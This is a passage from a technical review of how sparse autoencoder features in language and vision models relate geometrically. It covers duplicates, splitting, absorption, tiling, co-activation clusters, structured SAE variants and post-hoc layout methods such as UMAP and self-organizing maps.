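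Two features can have a moderate cosine because they share components. If each consists of four perpendicular components in equal parts, their cosine is 0.25 when they share one component and 0.5 when they share two. Leask and colleagues looked for such components by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 components and used about four of them for each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people and German. The components explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, but a language model given descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time.

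The "with" features come from separate SAEs, so they never compete to reconstruct the same input. In this comparison, for pairs with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in how similarly the features activated. Inside a single SAE, the sparsity penalty discourages such overlap, and features that look like duplicates may still differ. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found three features in Gemma-2-2B whose strongest examples were all the word "first". On prompts with equal numbers of "first", "second", "third" and so on, only one of the three responded more strongly to "first". The other two were about equally active on all the words.

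### Broad features and narrower versions

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. A smaller SAE for the same model has one feature for popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, and another for transit infrastructure, including bridges, tunnels and wormholes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is therefore related to at least two broader features that have little to do with each other. On a grid, it could be next to both only if they were close together.

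When a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several specific ones, researchers call this feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it using the set of inputs $\theta$ on which the broad feature is active:

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \quad (j \neq l).$$

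The narrow features jointly cover the broad one and hardly overlap. By this definition, the products of a split are almost never active together.

In the comments on their post, Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE splits into features for individual days in the 49,152-feature SAE, alongside a few that cover several days. The direction of the weekday feature is close to the mean of the individual days. If seven directions all have cosine $c$ with one another, their mean has cosine $\sqrt{(1 + 6c)/7}$ with each of them. That cosine is 0.38 even when the seven are perpendicular, and 0.76 when $c = 0.5$. A broad feature can therefore be a decoder neighbour of all its narrower versions even when they are much less similar to each other. But the broad and narrow features belong to different SAEs, so a map of the larger SAE may contain the narrow features without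 the broad one.

When a single SAE contains both features, every input about the Golden Gate Bridge should activate the tourist attraction feature as well as the bridge feature, but the sparsity penalty is higher for two active features than for one. The SAE can lower the penalty by adding the broad concept to the narrow feature's decoder direction and leaving the broad feature off for those inputs. This is called feature absorption. Shi and colleagues model it with one parameter, $\delta$. Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors for the broad and narrow concepts. The narrow feature contributes $c + \delta p$ and the broad feature contributes the remaining $(1 - \delta)p$, so the reconstruction is $c + p$ for any $\delta$.

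With decoder directions scaled to length 1, the L1 penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. The cosine between the two decoder directions, $\delta / \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, rises from 0 to 0.71 over the same range. After full absorption, the features are clear decoder neighbours but are never active together. Shi and colleagues caution that this kind of model doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would absorb. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general theory in which the cosines at the optimum depend on how features are jointly active. It explains splitting by a requirement that features switch off separately. A narrow concept and the broad concept that contains it cannot fully meet this requirement.

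### Tiles along a continuous quantity

An SAE can cover a continuous range, such as temperature or colour, with any number of features, each responsible for one stretch. This is called tiling. Splitting usually suggests distinct subtypes, but these ranges have no natural boundaries. The clearest example is in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where small SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty learned to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. Their decoder directions spread out like spokes, and each feature was active only on an arc around its own direction. With more features, the arcs became shorter and the loss fell slightly, until the circle held dozens of features.

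The gain comes from the L1 penalty, which falls as the feature directions get closer together. If the directions are evenly spaced at an angle $\varphi$, in radians, and the two nearest features reconstruct each point exactly, the penalty averaged around the circle is $\tan(\varphi/2)/(\varphi/2)$.

| Number of features | Cosine between adjacent features | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 |
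| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

The average can't fall below 1, so the gains shrink quickly, but they never quite reach zero. This calculation ignores the reconstruction error that trained SAEs allow. The decoder cosine between adjacent tiles rises with the number of features the SAE uses to cover the circle, so neighbours look unrelated with four tiles and nearly identical with 24.

Tiling may keep an SAE from learning rarer concepts, because adding features for a continuous concept keeps reducing the loss, while a second feature for a concept that is simply present or absent does not. In one simulation where only the most common concept was continuous, an SAE with 100 million features discovered just 3 million concepts. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of each added feature shrinks. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5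 and 2, the SAEs did not tile and the loss soon stopped falling. The paper does not establish which case real activations resemble.

Tiling does occur in real language models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million features. Ten of these cover the character count in overlapping ranges. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts, two features are active.

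Adjacent count features have similar decoder directions. As the distance between features grows, the cosine similarity of their directions becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this ripple to the model representing the count in only a few dimensions. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance in the average activations. Changing the count within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this representation.

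These ten features would suit a map very well because adjacent ones have similar directions and are active together. Both a pooling penalty and a smoothness penalty should therefore favour placing them in a row. The ripple would slightly complicate a map based on decoder cosine, because it makes some distant tiles look closer than those in between.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can also represent a curved structure without dividing it up. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. A small, fixed set of features spans the whole structure, and all of them contribute everywhere. A circle lies in a plane, so in principle two directions are enough, but because SAE activations can't be negative, a circle around the origin needs at least three. They count both shattering and dilution as tiling. In shattering, each feature covers its own region and hardly overlaps with the others. In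 dilution, several overlapping features are active at every point, and the group is much larger than the structure requires.

To see when each occurs, they built a benchmark with a known right answer from 48 structures: six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled the structures to the same typical size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four structures, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and $k$ between 3 and 25 on two million of these data points.

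The capture score was the share of a structure's variance that a few chosen features could reconstruct, using about as many features as the dimensions the structure occupies. It was best when $k$, the number of active features, was near 4. With a lower $k$, unrelated structures shared features and the SAE shattered them. With a higher $k$, many redundant features were active at each point. So $k$ helped determine which relations existed between features, and a map of the same data could look quite different at another value of $k$.

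In Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs of five types all showed dilution. Their reconstruction of structures such as days, colours and years kept improving as features were added, well beyond the number that capture would need. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature range and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. For years, some features followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The feature for years ending in 7 therefore has no single place in a row from 1900 to 1999. A two-dimensional map could arrange decades in one direction and last digits in the other, but each feature would then need a whole row or column instead of one position.

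Since the features of one structure are scattered through the dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues regroup them afterwards. They record which features are active on each input and fit the Ising model described earlier, in which $J_{ij}$ is the direct link between two features. They group strongly linked features, whether the link is positive or negative, then keep the groups whose activations lie close to a low-dimensional shape. The average sign of $J_{ij}$ across a group's pairs indicates how the SAE represents the structure. It is near $+1$ for capture, near $-1$ for shattering and in between for dilution.

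Seven weekday features that all exclude one another would score $-1$. Ten tiles in a row, each linked positively only to the adjacent ones, would have 9 positive and 36 negative pairs, for a score of $-0.6$. Most pairs in a group can therefore exclude each other even when the group has a clear order that a map could show.

On the benchmark, the method recovered the true groups, most cleanly with $k$ between about 8 and 16. In Llama, it found structures for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the links less clear.

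They also compared different SAEs trained on the same model. Individual features matched poorly, but when they compared only inputs from one structure, the arrangement of that structure matched closely across SAEs. Two topographic SAEs might likewise learn different features for temperature and still lay out temperature in the same order. The neighbourhoods would then be more repeatable than the features in them.

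### Siblings and chance companions

Clarke and colleagues looked for features that are active on the same token by scoring every pair with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. Jaccard similarity is low when one feature is much more frequent than the other, even if the rarer one never appears without it. For example, if a broad feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of those, their similarity is only 0.1.

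The clusters often have a hub linked to several spokes, which are not linked directly to each other. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, seven spokes each respond to a different day of the week, and the hub activates with a spoke when the token has no space before it. Viewed alone, the hub looks like a second "Tuesday" feature, and its role is clear only when it is viewed with the spokes. Clarke and colleagues found similar clusters for words for citizens of a country, with a hub that appears to separate "German" from "Germans".

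Some clusters lack an obvious member. The cluster for months has no "May", although the SAE has a feature for it. In Gemma-2-2B, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". The "one" feature was the closest to a direction that Clarke and colleagues had trained to detect number words, but it seldom activated with the others. A map based on decoder directions would probably place "one" with the other numbers, unlike a map based on co-activation.

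Other clusters contain features for different degrees of one concept. One cluster in Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of" activate both the "some" and "all" features, and the "all" feature is relatively stronger when the quantity is larger. In GPT-2 Small, another cluster has features for different uses of "how", and several activate together when the use is ambiguous.

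Co-activation can also link concepts that merely appear in the same place. In GPT-2 Small, a cluster of five features is active on the random-looking characters in links to social media posts. Four of them are active at different positions in the string, while the fifth mostly responds to lower-case letters. Decoder directions can also reflect associations. For example, in the breakdown by Leask and colleagues, the feature for the Android operating system contains a component for Californian cities. Shi and colleagues explain that when a dictionary is too small, an SAE can merge correlated concepts into a single feature, which no layout could then separate.

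The clusters shrink in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features and found that the average number of active features per token levelled off at about 30, so each token used a smaller share of the dictionary as the SAEs grew. Pairs that were active together more often than chance also became less common. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE has to combine a feature for "red" with one for "circle", whereas a large one has room for a "red circle" feature. They expect clusters that arise from ambiguity to behave differently, and perhaps to grow as the possible meanings get their own features.

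Part of the shrinkage may come from the method. A limit of 200 features allows a cluster to contain a quarter of the smallest SAE but only 0.4 per cent of the largest, which may require a stricter cut-off for links. The decline in pairs that exceed chance doesn't depend on that limit, however. (A pooling penalty could partly counteract the decline, since it makes combinations of neighbours cheaper.)

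### What each penalty should bring together

No experiment has tested which of these relations would hold between neighbouring features in a topographic SAE, so the following predictions are based on how the penalties work.

| Relation | Pooling penalty | Smoothness penalty on decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Together if both are active; also rewards new copies | Together; also rewards new copies |
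| Broad and narrow | Together, unless absorption is complete | Together, especially after absorption |
| Adjacent tiles | Together if their ranges overlap | Together if the tiling is fine |
| Siblings | Only through a shared partner | Together if they share a large component |
| Same texts, unlike concepts | Together if active on the same tokens | Apart, unless the directions share a component |

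A smoothness penalty on responses should behave much like pooling, since both depend on joint activity, but it would treat rare features differently. Under pooling, pairs that are often active together dominate the layout, whereas a correlation adjusts for how often each feature is active. For example, if a narrow feature is active on 0.1 per cent of tokens, always together with a broad feature active on 1 per cent, their correlation is still about 0.3.

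Pooling might also reduce absorption. In the model with $\delta$ above, L1 is lowest when the narrow feature completely absorbs the broad one. If the two features are side by side, the 3 × 3 pooling penalty is lowest at a $\delta$ of about 0.65, which keeps the broad feature active at about a third of its normal strength. A reader browsing the map would still see the tourist-attraction feature respond to the Golden Gate Bridge.

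Mutually exclusive concepts are the main difficulty. Placing "Monday" beside "Tuesday" doesn't lower the pooling penalty, because they never share a token. The penalty doesn't push them apart, but the positions next to "Monday" will go to features that are active with it, perhaps for dates or for words at the start of a sentence. Placing features by how correlated their responses are doesn't help either, because two exclusive features that are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens have a correlation of $-0.001$, practically the same as two unrelated ones.

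A hub could bring the seven days together indirectly. The hub in GPT-2 Small would have enough grid neighbours to fit all seven, and each day would reduce the penalty on the tokens it shares with the hub. Every day would then be within two steps of every other. But this hub is active only when there is no space before the word, which limits its effect, and a larger SAE might replace it with separate features for each day with and without the space.

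Rewarding exclusion directly would not work, because nearly all features for single words exclude each other. "Monday" is no more likely to share a token with "banana" than with "Tuesday". The weekdays are special because they are alternatives for the same places in a sentence. If each day filled a seventh of 1,000 places that call for a weekday, and the features were independent, "Monday" and "Tuesday" would both be active on about 20 of those tokens, but in fact they are never active together. "Banana" would hardly ever be active in those places anyway, so its absence alongside "Monday" is no evidence of a relationship. The Ising model can in principle detect the difference, because it conditions on which other features are active, including any that mark a place for a weekday. A pooling or smoothness penalty depends only on the neighbouring features themselves, so it cannot use that information.

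## What have other kinds of imposed structure done for sparse autoencoders?

Other kinds of structure that researchers have imposed on SAEs provide some indirect evidence on the predictions above. How relevant that evidence is to a grid depends on what the structure links. An SAE's activations form a table with one row per input (a token or an image patch) and one column per feature. A penalty that links columns relates features to each other, as a grid does. Other penalties link rows, so that neighbouring image patches get similar activations, or link the neurons that each decoder direction writes to. Linking rows or neurons can change which features the SAE learns, but it doesn't position those features relative to each other.

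### Fixed groups of features

Group SAEs come closest to a grid. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes three months of work by Logan Riggs, Jannik Brinkmann and a co-author of the paper on circular weekdays. The three researchers wanted an SAE to learn structures like the weekday circle directly, so that nobody would have to find them by clustering afterwards.

The team divided the features into equal-sized groups and replaced the L1 penalty with a pooling penalty on these groups. Unlike the groups on a grid, these groups don't overlap.

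The first test used artificial data with known structure. The team placed 1,600 ellipses, which they call circles, at random in a 200-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of random points from about 16 of them. Because activations can't be negative, they expected an SAE to use four features per circle, since three can reach every point but with a higher L1 penalty. Two ordinary SAEs, with 12,800 and 25,600 features, found the planes of the circles but recovered only about half of the variance. The larger one used about twice as many features per circle as the smaller one, which is tiling again, whereas a successful group SAE would have used only four.

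The group SAE placed both features of a group in the plane of the same circle, but the two features were copies of each other. The pooling penalty should cause the same duplication on a grid. The team fixed the duplication in the group SAE with an extra penalty on positive dot products within a group, which made the two directions perpendicular. They never solved the problem of several groups covering the same circle.

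A short calculation suggests that this happens because the penalty is lower with extra groups, even when the data contain only circles. Two perpendicular features in one group can reconstruct any point on the quarter circle between them with a penalty of exactly 1. Four features in two groups cover two opposite quarters in this way. In the other two quarters, the active features belong to different groups, and the penalty averages 1.27. Two more groups would lower the penalty to 1 everywhere, using eight features instead of four.

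The team then trained group SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. At equal sparsity, these explained slightly more variance than an ordinary ReLU SAE and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But that baseline was already far behind the state of the art, and the advantage disappeared with gated and TopK versions, with TopK working especially badly. In many groups the two features were active on much the same tokens, so the penalty did bring co-active features together. However, the planes they spanned contained little of interest, and the author thinks clustering an ordinary SAE's features might well have found the same examples.

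The author also took sentences ending in the name of a month and looked at the 25 features most involved. In the group SAE, about half of them shared a group with another of the 25, far more than expected by chance in a dictionary of thousands of features. Many of the group SAE's features responded to several adjacent months, whereas the ordinary SAE's features mostly responded to one. Both changes would be desirable in a topographic map. However, the circle of months appeared in both SAEs' reconstructions, and both SAEs still needed many features to cover it.

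Fixed groups and grids share another problem. The loss is lower when related features are in the same group, but nothing pushes a feature towards a group it isn't already in. The author trained an SAE on artificial data, shuffled its features among the groups and resumed training, but the SAE could not sort them back. The original run probably succeeded because the data were simple enough for the right features to form together from the start, and the author doubts this would happen with text. The image dictionaries did form maps during training, but they had only a few hundred elements.

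The author considered several ways to let features change places. One was to reassign the groups periodically, according to which features were active together, but the team never tried it. Another was to make the link between two active features weaker the farther apart they are in the list, which amounts to a one-dimensional map. The most ambitious was to give every group an adjustable position in a one- or two-dimensional space, where related groups attract each other and unrelated ones repel each other.

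The author tested such a space without an SAE, on points that were supposed to form pairs. When only one pair occurred at a time, the pairs came together. When several pairs could occur in the same example by chance, the pairs still formed, but weak attraction between unrelated points bent the whole arrangement into a ring. The overall shape of a map can therefore come from the forces that arrange it, even when the small-scale neighbourhoods are right.

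The author is now sceptical of the whole approach, because a model may contain far more multi-dimensional structures than concepts, and it is hard to tell whether two grouped features are parts of one structure or simply correlated. Strong alternatives also exist, such as clustering the features of an ordinary SAE or training a Matryoshka SAE, in which nested portions of the feature list must each reconstruct the input. A commenter who had tried to recover hierarchies with group sparsity reported struggling even with toy data.

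### Block and graph priors

A 2025 series of posts on LessWrong approached the problem through probability. A prior is an assumption about how activations vary together before one has seen the data. A block prior treats features in the same category as correlated and all others as independent. A graph prior makes linked features have similar activations, which leads to the penalty

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2 = z^{\top} L z,$$

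where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between features $i$ and $j$, and $L$, the graph Laplacian, is the diagonal matrix of each feature's total link strength minus $W$. If $W$ linked grid neighbours, this would be a smoothness penalty on responses, so the method could in principle produce a map.

Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, the fourth post in the series, tried a graph penalty on a crosscoder for GPT-2, using the TinyStories collection of short stories. Its reconstruction score was 0.935 and 84.7 per cent of its features were dead, compared with 0.940 and 92.8 per cent for a crosscoder with an L1 penalty. The researchers count the dead features as sparsity, but so few features are alive in either crosscoder that neither is a good starting point for a map.

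They also checked whether the crosscoder placed similar sentences close together. With either penalty, fewer than one of a sentence's 64 nearest neighbours was a true neighbour on average (0.86 with the graph and 0.82 without). They interpret the difference as better local structure, but it is tiny and comes from a single comparison. The crosscoder without the graph did slightly better on a second measure that accounts for ranking.

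It is also unclear whether this experiment arranged features. Li, Panteleev and colleagues describe the graph as linking features, but they built it from similarities between sentences, so the penalty may have smoothed activations across similar sentences instead. They also discuss block priors but report no results for them in this post. Results were still pending for their "ladder" SAE, which would have separate levels for fine and coarse features.

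An unstructured prior, which pulls all features towards zero in the same way, lowered the reconstruction score to 0.687. In the next post, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such a prior in a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, trained on a one-layer language model. They added random noise to the activations, expecting features to move apart to avoid overlapping. Instead, reconstruction got worse and many features died, probably because of the pull towards zero. At $k = 64$, the decoder directions of the surviving features were slightly more similar to each other than in the ordinary SAE. The series shows that a poorly chosen prior can do a lot of damage, but provides hardly any evidence about arranging features.

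### Links between neurons

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, had clearer success with a graph over the neurons of Llama-3-8B. They linked two neurons if their activations were similar across a set of prompts. The penalty on each decoder direction is $d^{\top} L d$, the same expression as above, but with the weights of one direction in place of the activations of many features. It is high when a direction gives very different weights to strongly linked neurons. (The researchers also adjust for how many links each neuron has.)

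They used the resulting directions to make the model refuse harmful requests. Their score is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses minus the percentage of harmless requests it refuses, averaged over five training runs. On JailbreakBench, the score rose from 58.8 with an ordinary SAE to 78.9 with the graph penalty, and on HarmBench it rose from 57.3 to 74.1. The rest of the procedure was the same.

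Yeon and colleagues also compared different graphs. The score was 53.6 without a graph and 60.1 with a random one. Three graphs built from the neurons' activity scored between 82.8 and 86.7, and their preferred graph scored higher still. Most of the gain therefore came from which neurons were linked rather than from smoothing itself. But the experiment measured steering, and its SAEs also learned from labels that marked prompts as harmful or harmless, so it doesn't show that the features became easier to interpret.

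This penalty does not produce a map either. It adds up one term per decoder direction, and each term depends only on that direction. Reordering the features leaves the total unchanged, so their order is as arbitrary as in an ordinary SAE.

### Links between image patches

An ordinary SAE's loss also ignores the order of its inputs. Shuffling the patches of an image changes neither the features the SAE assigns to each patch nor the loss. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this makes an SAE likely to divide one object among several features, or to leave holes in the area where a feature is active. They first checked that the activations of DINOv2, a vision model, have spatial structure an SAE could use. Adjacent patches predicted a patch's activations better than random patches from the same image did.

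Mencattini and colleagues' Spatial-SAE gives each patch a smooth code, which the encoder predicts from the surrounding patches, and a local code for whatever is left, such as boundaries and small objects. One penalty encourages adjacent patches to have similar smooth codes, and another encourages them to have different local codes. On artificial data with known concepts, this method recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. Some of the improvement could come from splitting the code in two, so they also trained the split version without the spatial penalties. Adding the penalties raised F1, a measure of how accurately features detect concepts, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

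On DINOv2 with TopK, the best feature for each type of object or surface reached an average of 65.4 per cent of the F1 score of a classifier trained for the purpose, up from 57.5 per cent. A measure of how well the codes follow the boundaries of regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9, although the smoothness penalty rewards something close to this. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail. The ordinary SAE explained a larger share of the variance, by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that vary quickly.

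The patches have positions in the image, but the features have no positions. The penalty adds up the differences between two patches feature by feature, so the order of the features doesn't affect it. Feature order wouldn't affect a penalty linking successive tokens in a text either. According to Mencattini and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues have criticised language-model SAEs for treating tokens as independent even though text has a temporal structure. Linking tokens might yield steadier features, but a map would still need a separate term that links the features.

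*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) also arranges patches, using a TopK SAE for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. The method divides each image into regions based on the model's attention and the distances between patches. One penalty encourages the patches in a region to share a small set of features, and another makes the regions compete for each feature. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. Explained variance stayed above 0.99, and the number of active features fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, depending on the layer.

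The overlap score uses the same kind of regions that the training rewards, so we would expect some improvement. The improvement came entirely from the competition between regions. The competition penalty alone raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.568, the sharing penalty alone left it almost unchanged at 0.522, and using both gave 0.555.

A separate measure of whether each feature has a single meaning gave mixed results. At layer 15, the score for images rose from 0.492 to 0.518 among features that respond to both images and text, but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 among features that respond only to images. The share of image-only features also rose, from 27 to 58 per cent. Weighting the two types by their shares gives an average image score that fell from 0.488 to 0.473. This average also fell at layers 10 and 20, and rose only at layer 5. Liao and colleagues emphasise the features that respond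 to both, whose scores improved at every layer tested, for text as well as images.

### Trees of features

Unlike these methods, *Tree SAE* by Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) relates features to each other by arranging them in a tree. A feature can be active only if its parent is active. Each level, together with the levels above it, must also reconstruct the input. This requirement favors parents that represent part of the child's concept, so that the child doesn't represent all of it. They trained versions with two and four levels and about 24,600 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small.

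At the same L0, Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and their features scored about as well as those of Matryoshka SAEs on an automated interpretability test. To test the tree itself, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to find the direction of each child feature's concept, then checked whether both the parent and the child were among the five features closest to that direction. Substantially more parent-child pairs passed this test in Tree SAEs than in the alternatives.

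The test is necessary because unrelated features can be active together. In one Tree SAE, a feature for political words such as "Republican" was active only when a feature for time words such as "morning" was. The time feature was weakly active on the political words, so it looked like the parent of the political feature even though the two were unrelated. A pooling penalty could place such a pair side by side for the same reason.

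The tree also contains relations that a map might miss. Where a child was never active without its parent, the average absolute cosine between their decoder directions was only 0.044, so a map based on decoder similarity would separate many children from their parents. A map based on co-activation would keep them together. But children of the same parent were active together less than 3 per cent of the time, so, as with the weekdays, this map would not directly place siblings next to each other.

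Tree SAEs can also move features during training, which the group SAE could not. Every few thousand steps, the method reassigns dead children to parents whose inputs still have a large total reconstruction error. In a four-level SAE, this reduced dead features to almost zero, whereas 8 per cent of the third level stayed dead without it. The main models still had more dead features than the other SAEs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the tree's rigidity. They suggest letting a child be partly active without its parent.

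Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, fix the hierarchy in advance. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-features, at most one of which can be active. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus an offset in a small subspace. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the architecture reconstructed activations better and had less absorption than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level features.

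It also had fewer separate features for the same thing in different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. The difference between two versions can range from 0, if all eight features are the same, to 16, if none are. The difference between English and French averaged 8.4, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE, and it was also smaller for the other five language pairs.

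The reconstruction result is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline was not an SAE of the same size and sparsity. The hierarchical SAE had at least 16 times as many sub-features as top-level features. Up to 32 sub-features could be active alongside the 32 top-level features, which alone should improve reconstruction. However, the extra features added very little computation, which is an advantage if computation is the main constraint.

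### When does structure help?

One plausible explanation is that imposed structure helps only when the data already have that structure. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE architecture assumes something about how concepts are arranged, which limits the concepts it can find. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* adds that SAEs fail systematically when the data violate the assumption, for instance when concepts differ in how many dimensions they occupy. Putting features in groups of exactly two is a strong assumption of this kind. It could suit a circle, but not a feature without closely related features, and most features may have none. The random graph of Yeon and colleagues is the most direct test of the idea, because it had the wrong links and most of the benefit disappeared.

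Matching the groups' dimension to the data's is not enough, however, because the penalty also has to be lowest for the arrangement one wants. The artificial circles and the groups were both two-dimensional, yet the SAE still covered each circle several times. Goodfire has since returned to the idea with block-sparse featurizers, which use a block of directions instead of a single direction as the basic unit. The motivation is that a concept like "tree" varies along many axes, such as species and season. A block can keep related directions together, but it doesn't determine which blocks should be neighbours.

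Another difference may matter more for a grid. In most of the successful cases, the SAE didn't have to discover which items belonged together.

| Method | What it arranges | Where the arrangement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Group SAE | Features | Training must sort features into fixed groups |
| Graph-regularised SAE | Input neurons | Measured activity, before training |
| Spatial-SAE | Image patches | Positions in the image |
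| Structured SAE for images and text | Image patches | Attention and position |
| Hierarchical SAE | Features | Each parent has its own sub-features |
| Tree SAE | Features | Parents reassigned during training |

A topographic SAE has to learn its features and arrange them at the same time, because the features do not exist before training. Patches already have positions by then, as do neurons once someone has measured which ones are active together. The group SAE also has to learn and arrange its features together, but the topographic SAE further assumes that every feature has eight neighbours.

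Periodic reassignment, which worked in the Tree SAE, would be even easier on a grid, where features can trade places without affecting the reconstruction. At intervals during training, one could try swapping pairs of features and keep the swaps that lower the pooling penalty over a large sample of text. Testing every pair in a large dictionary would take too long, but it would be enough to try swaps that bring co-active features together. After each round of swaps, the features would continue to adapt to their new neighbours. Swapping only at the end of training would produce a post-hoc layout, because the features could no longer adapt.

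## Can the map be drawn after training instead?

Anyone with a finished SAE can compute a post-hoc layout for it without retraining. This requires a measure of how closely two features are related and a method for turning those measurements into positions.

Comparing features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions takes the least compute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this on models that detect suicidal ideation, to see whether features for similar psychological topics lie close together. Co-activation and text labels are other options. For labels, a language model describes each feature, and a second model turns the descriptions into vectors, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors.

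Unlike the training penalties, labels can bring "Monday" and "Tuesday" together, because the two descriptions would be almost identical. But wrong labels put features in the wrong place. In a follow-up comment on *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a contributor described a large group of GPT-2 features that track the previous token. A graph built from decoder directions had put them together, but most of their machine-written descriptions were wrong, so a map of labels might well have scattered them.

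### Placing the features

Most published feature maps use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which *UMAP* (2018) introduced. It first finds each feature's nearest neighbours, often 15 of them, and gives the link from feature $i$ to its neighbour $j$ the weight

$$p_{j|i} = \exp\Big(-\frac{D_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\Big).$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the two features, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from feature $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The scale $\sigma_i$ varies so that every feature has about the same total weight. The weights for the two directions of a link then combine into $p_{ij} = p_{j|i} + p_{i|j} - p_{j|i}\,p_{i|j}$.

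Next, UMAP gives each feature a position $y_i$ on the plane and moves these positions to minimise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1 - p_{ij}) \log\frac{1 - p_{ij}}{1 - q_{ij}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^{2b}}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ control how tightly points can pack. With the values in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), about 1.93 and 0.79, a pair of features contributes the following to the loss:

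| Distance on the map | Fully linked pair ($p = 1$) | Unlinked pair ($p = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 0.01 |

Linked features therefore attract each other, and unlinked ones repel each other. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so UMAP computes the repulsion for only a random sample of them at each step. The loss is nearly the same whether two unlinked features are 3 or 10 units apart, so the size of the gap between two groups on a UMAP plot means little.

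The tightness of a group is also a poor guide to how similar its features are. Because of $\rho_i$, a feature's nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, whether their cosine is 0.9 or 0.2. A cluster of near-duplicates can therefore look much like a group of loosely related features, and a feature unrelated to all the others is still pulled towards one of them. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists both problems among UMAP's common faults: it doesn't preserve global structure, and it shows data as about equally dense everywhere.

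Kohonen's self-organizing map starts with a fixed grid. Each cell $k$ has a reference vector $c_k$ with as many entries as a decoder direction. For each feature in turn, the method finds the cell whose vector is closest to the decoder direction $d_i$, then moves that cell's vector and those around it towards $d_i$. Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026), in *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions*, give the standard rule, which is

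$$c_k \leftarrow c_k + \eta\, e^{-s_k^2 / 2\sigma^2}\,(d_i - c_k),$$

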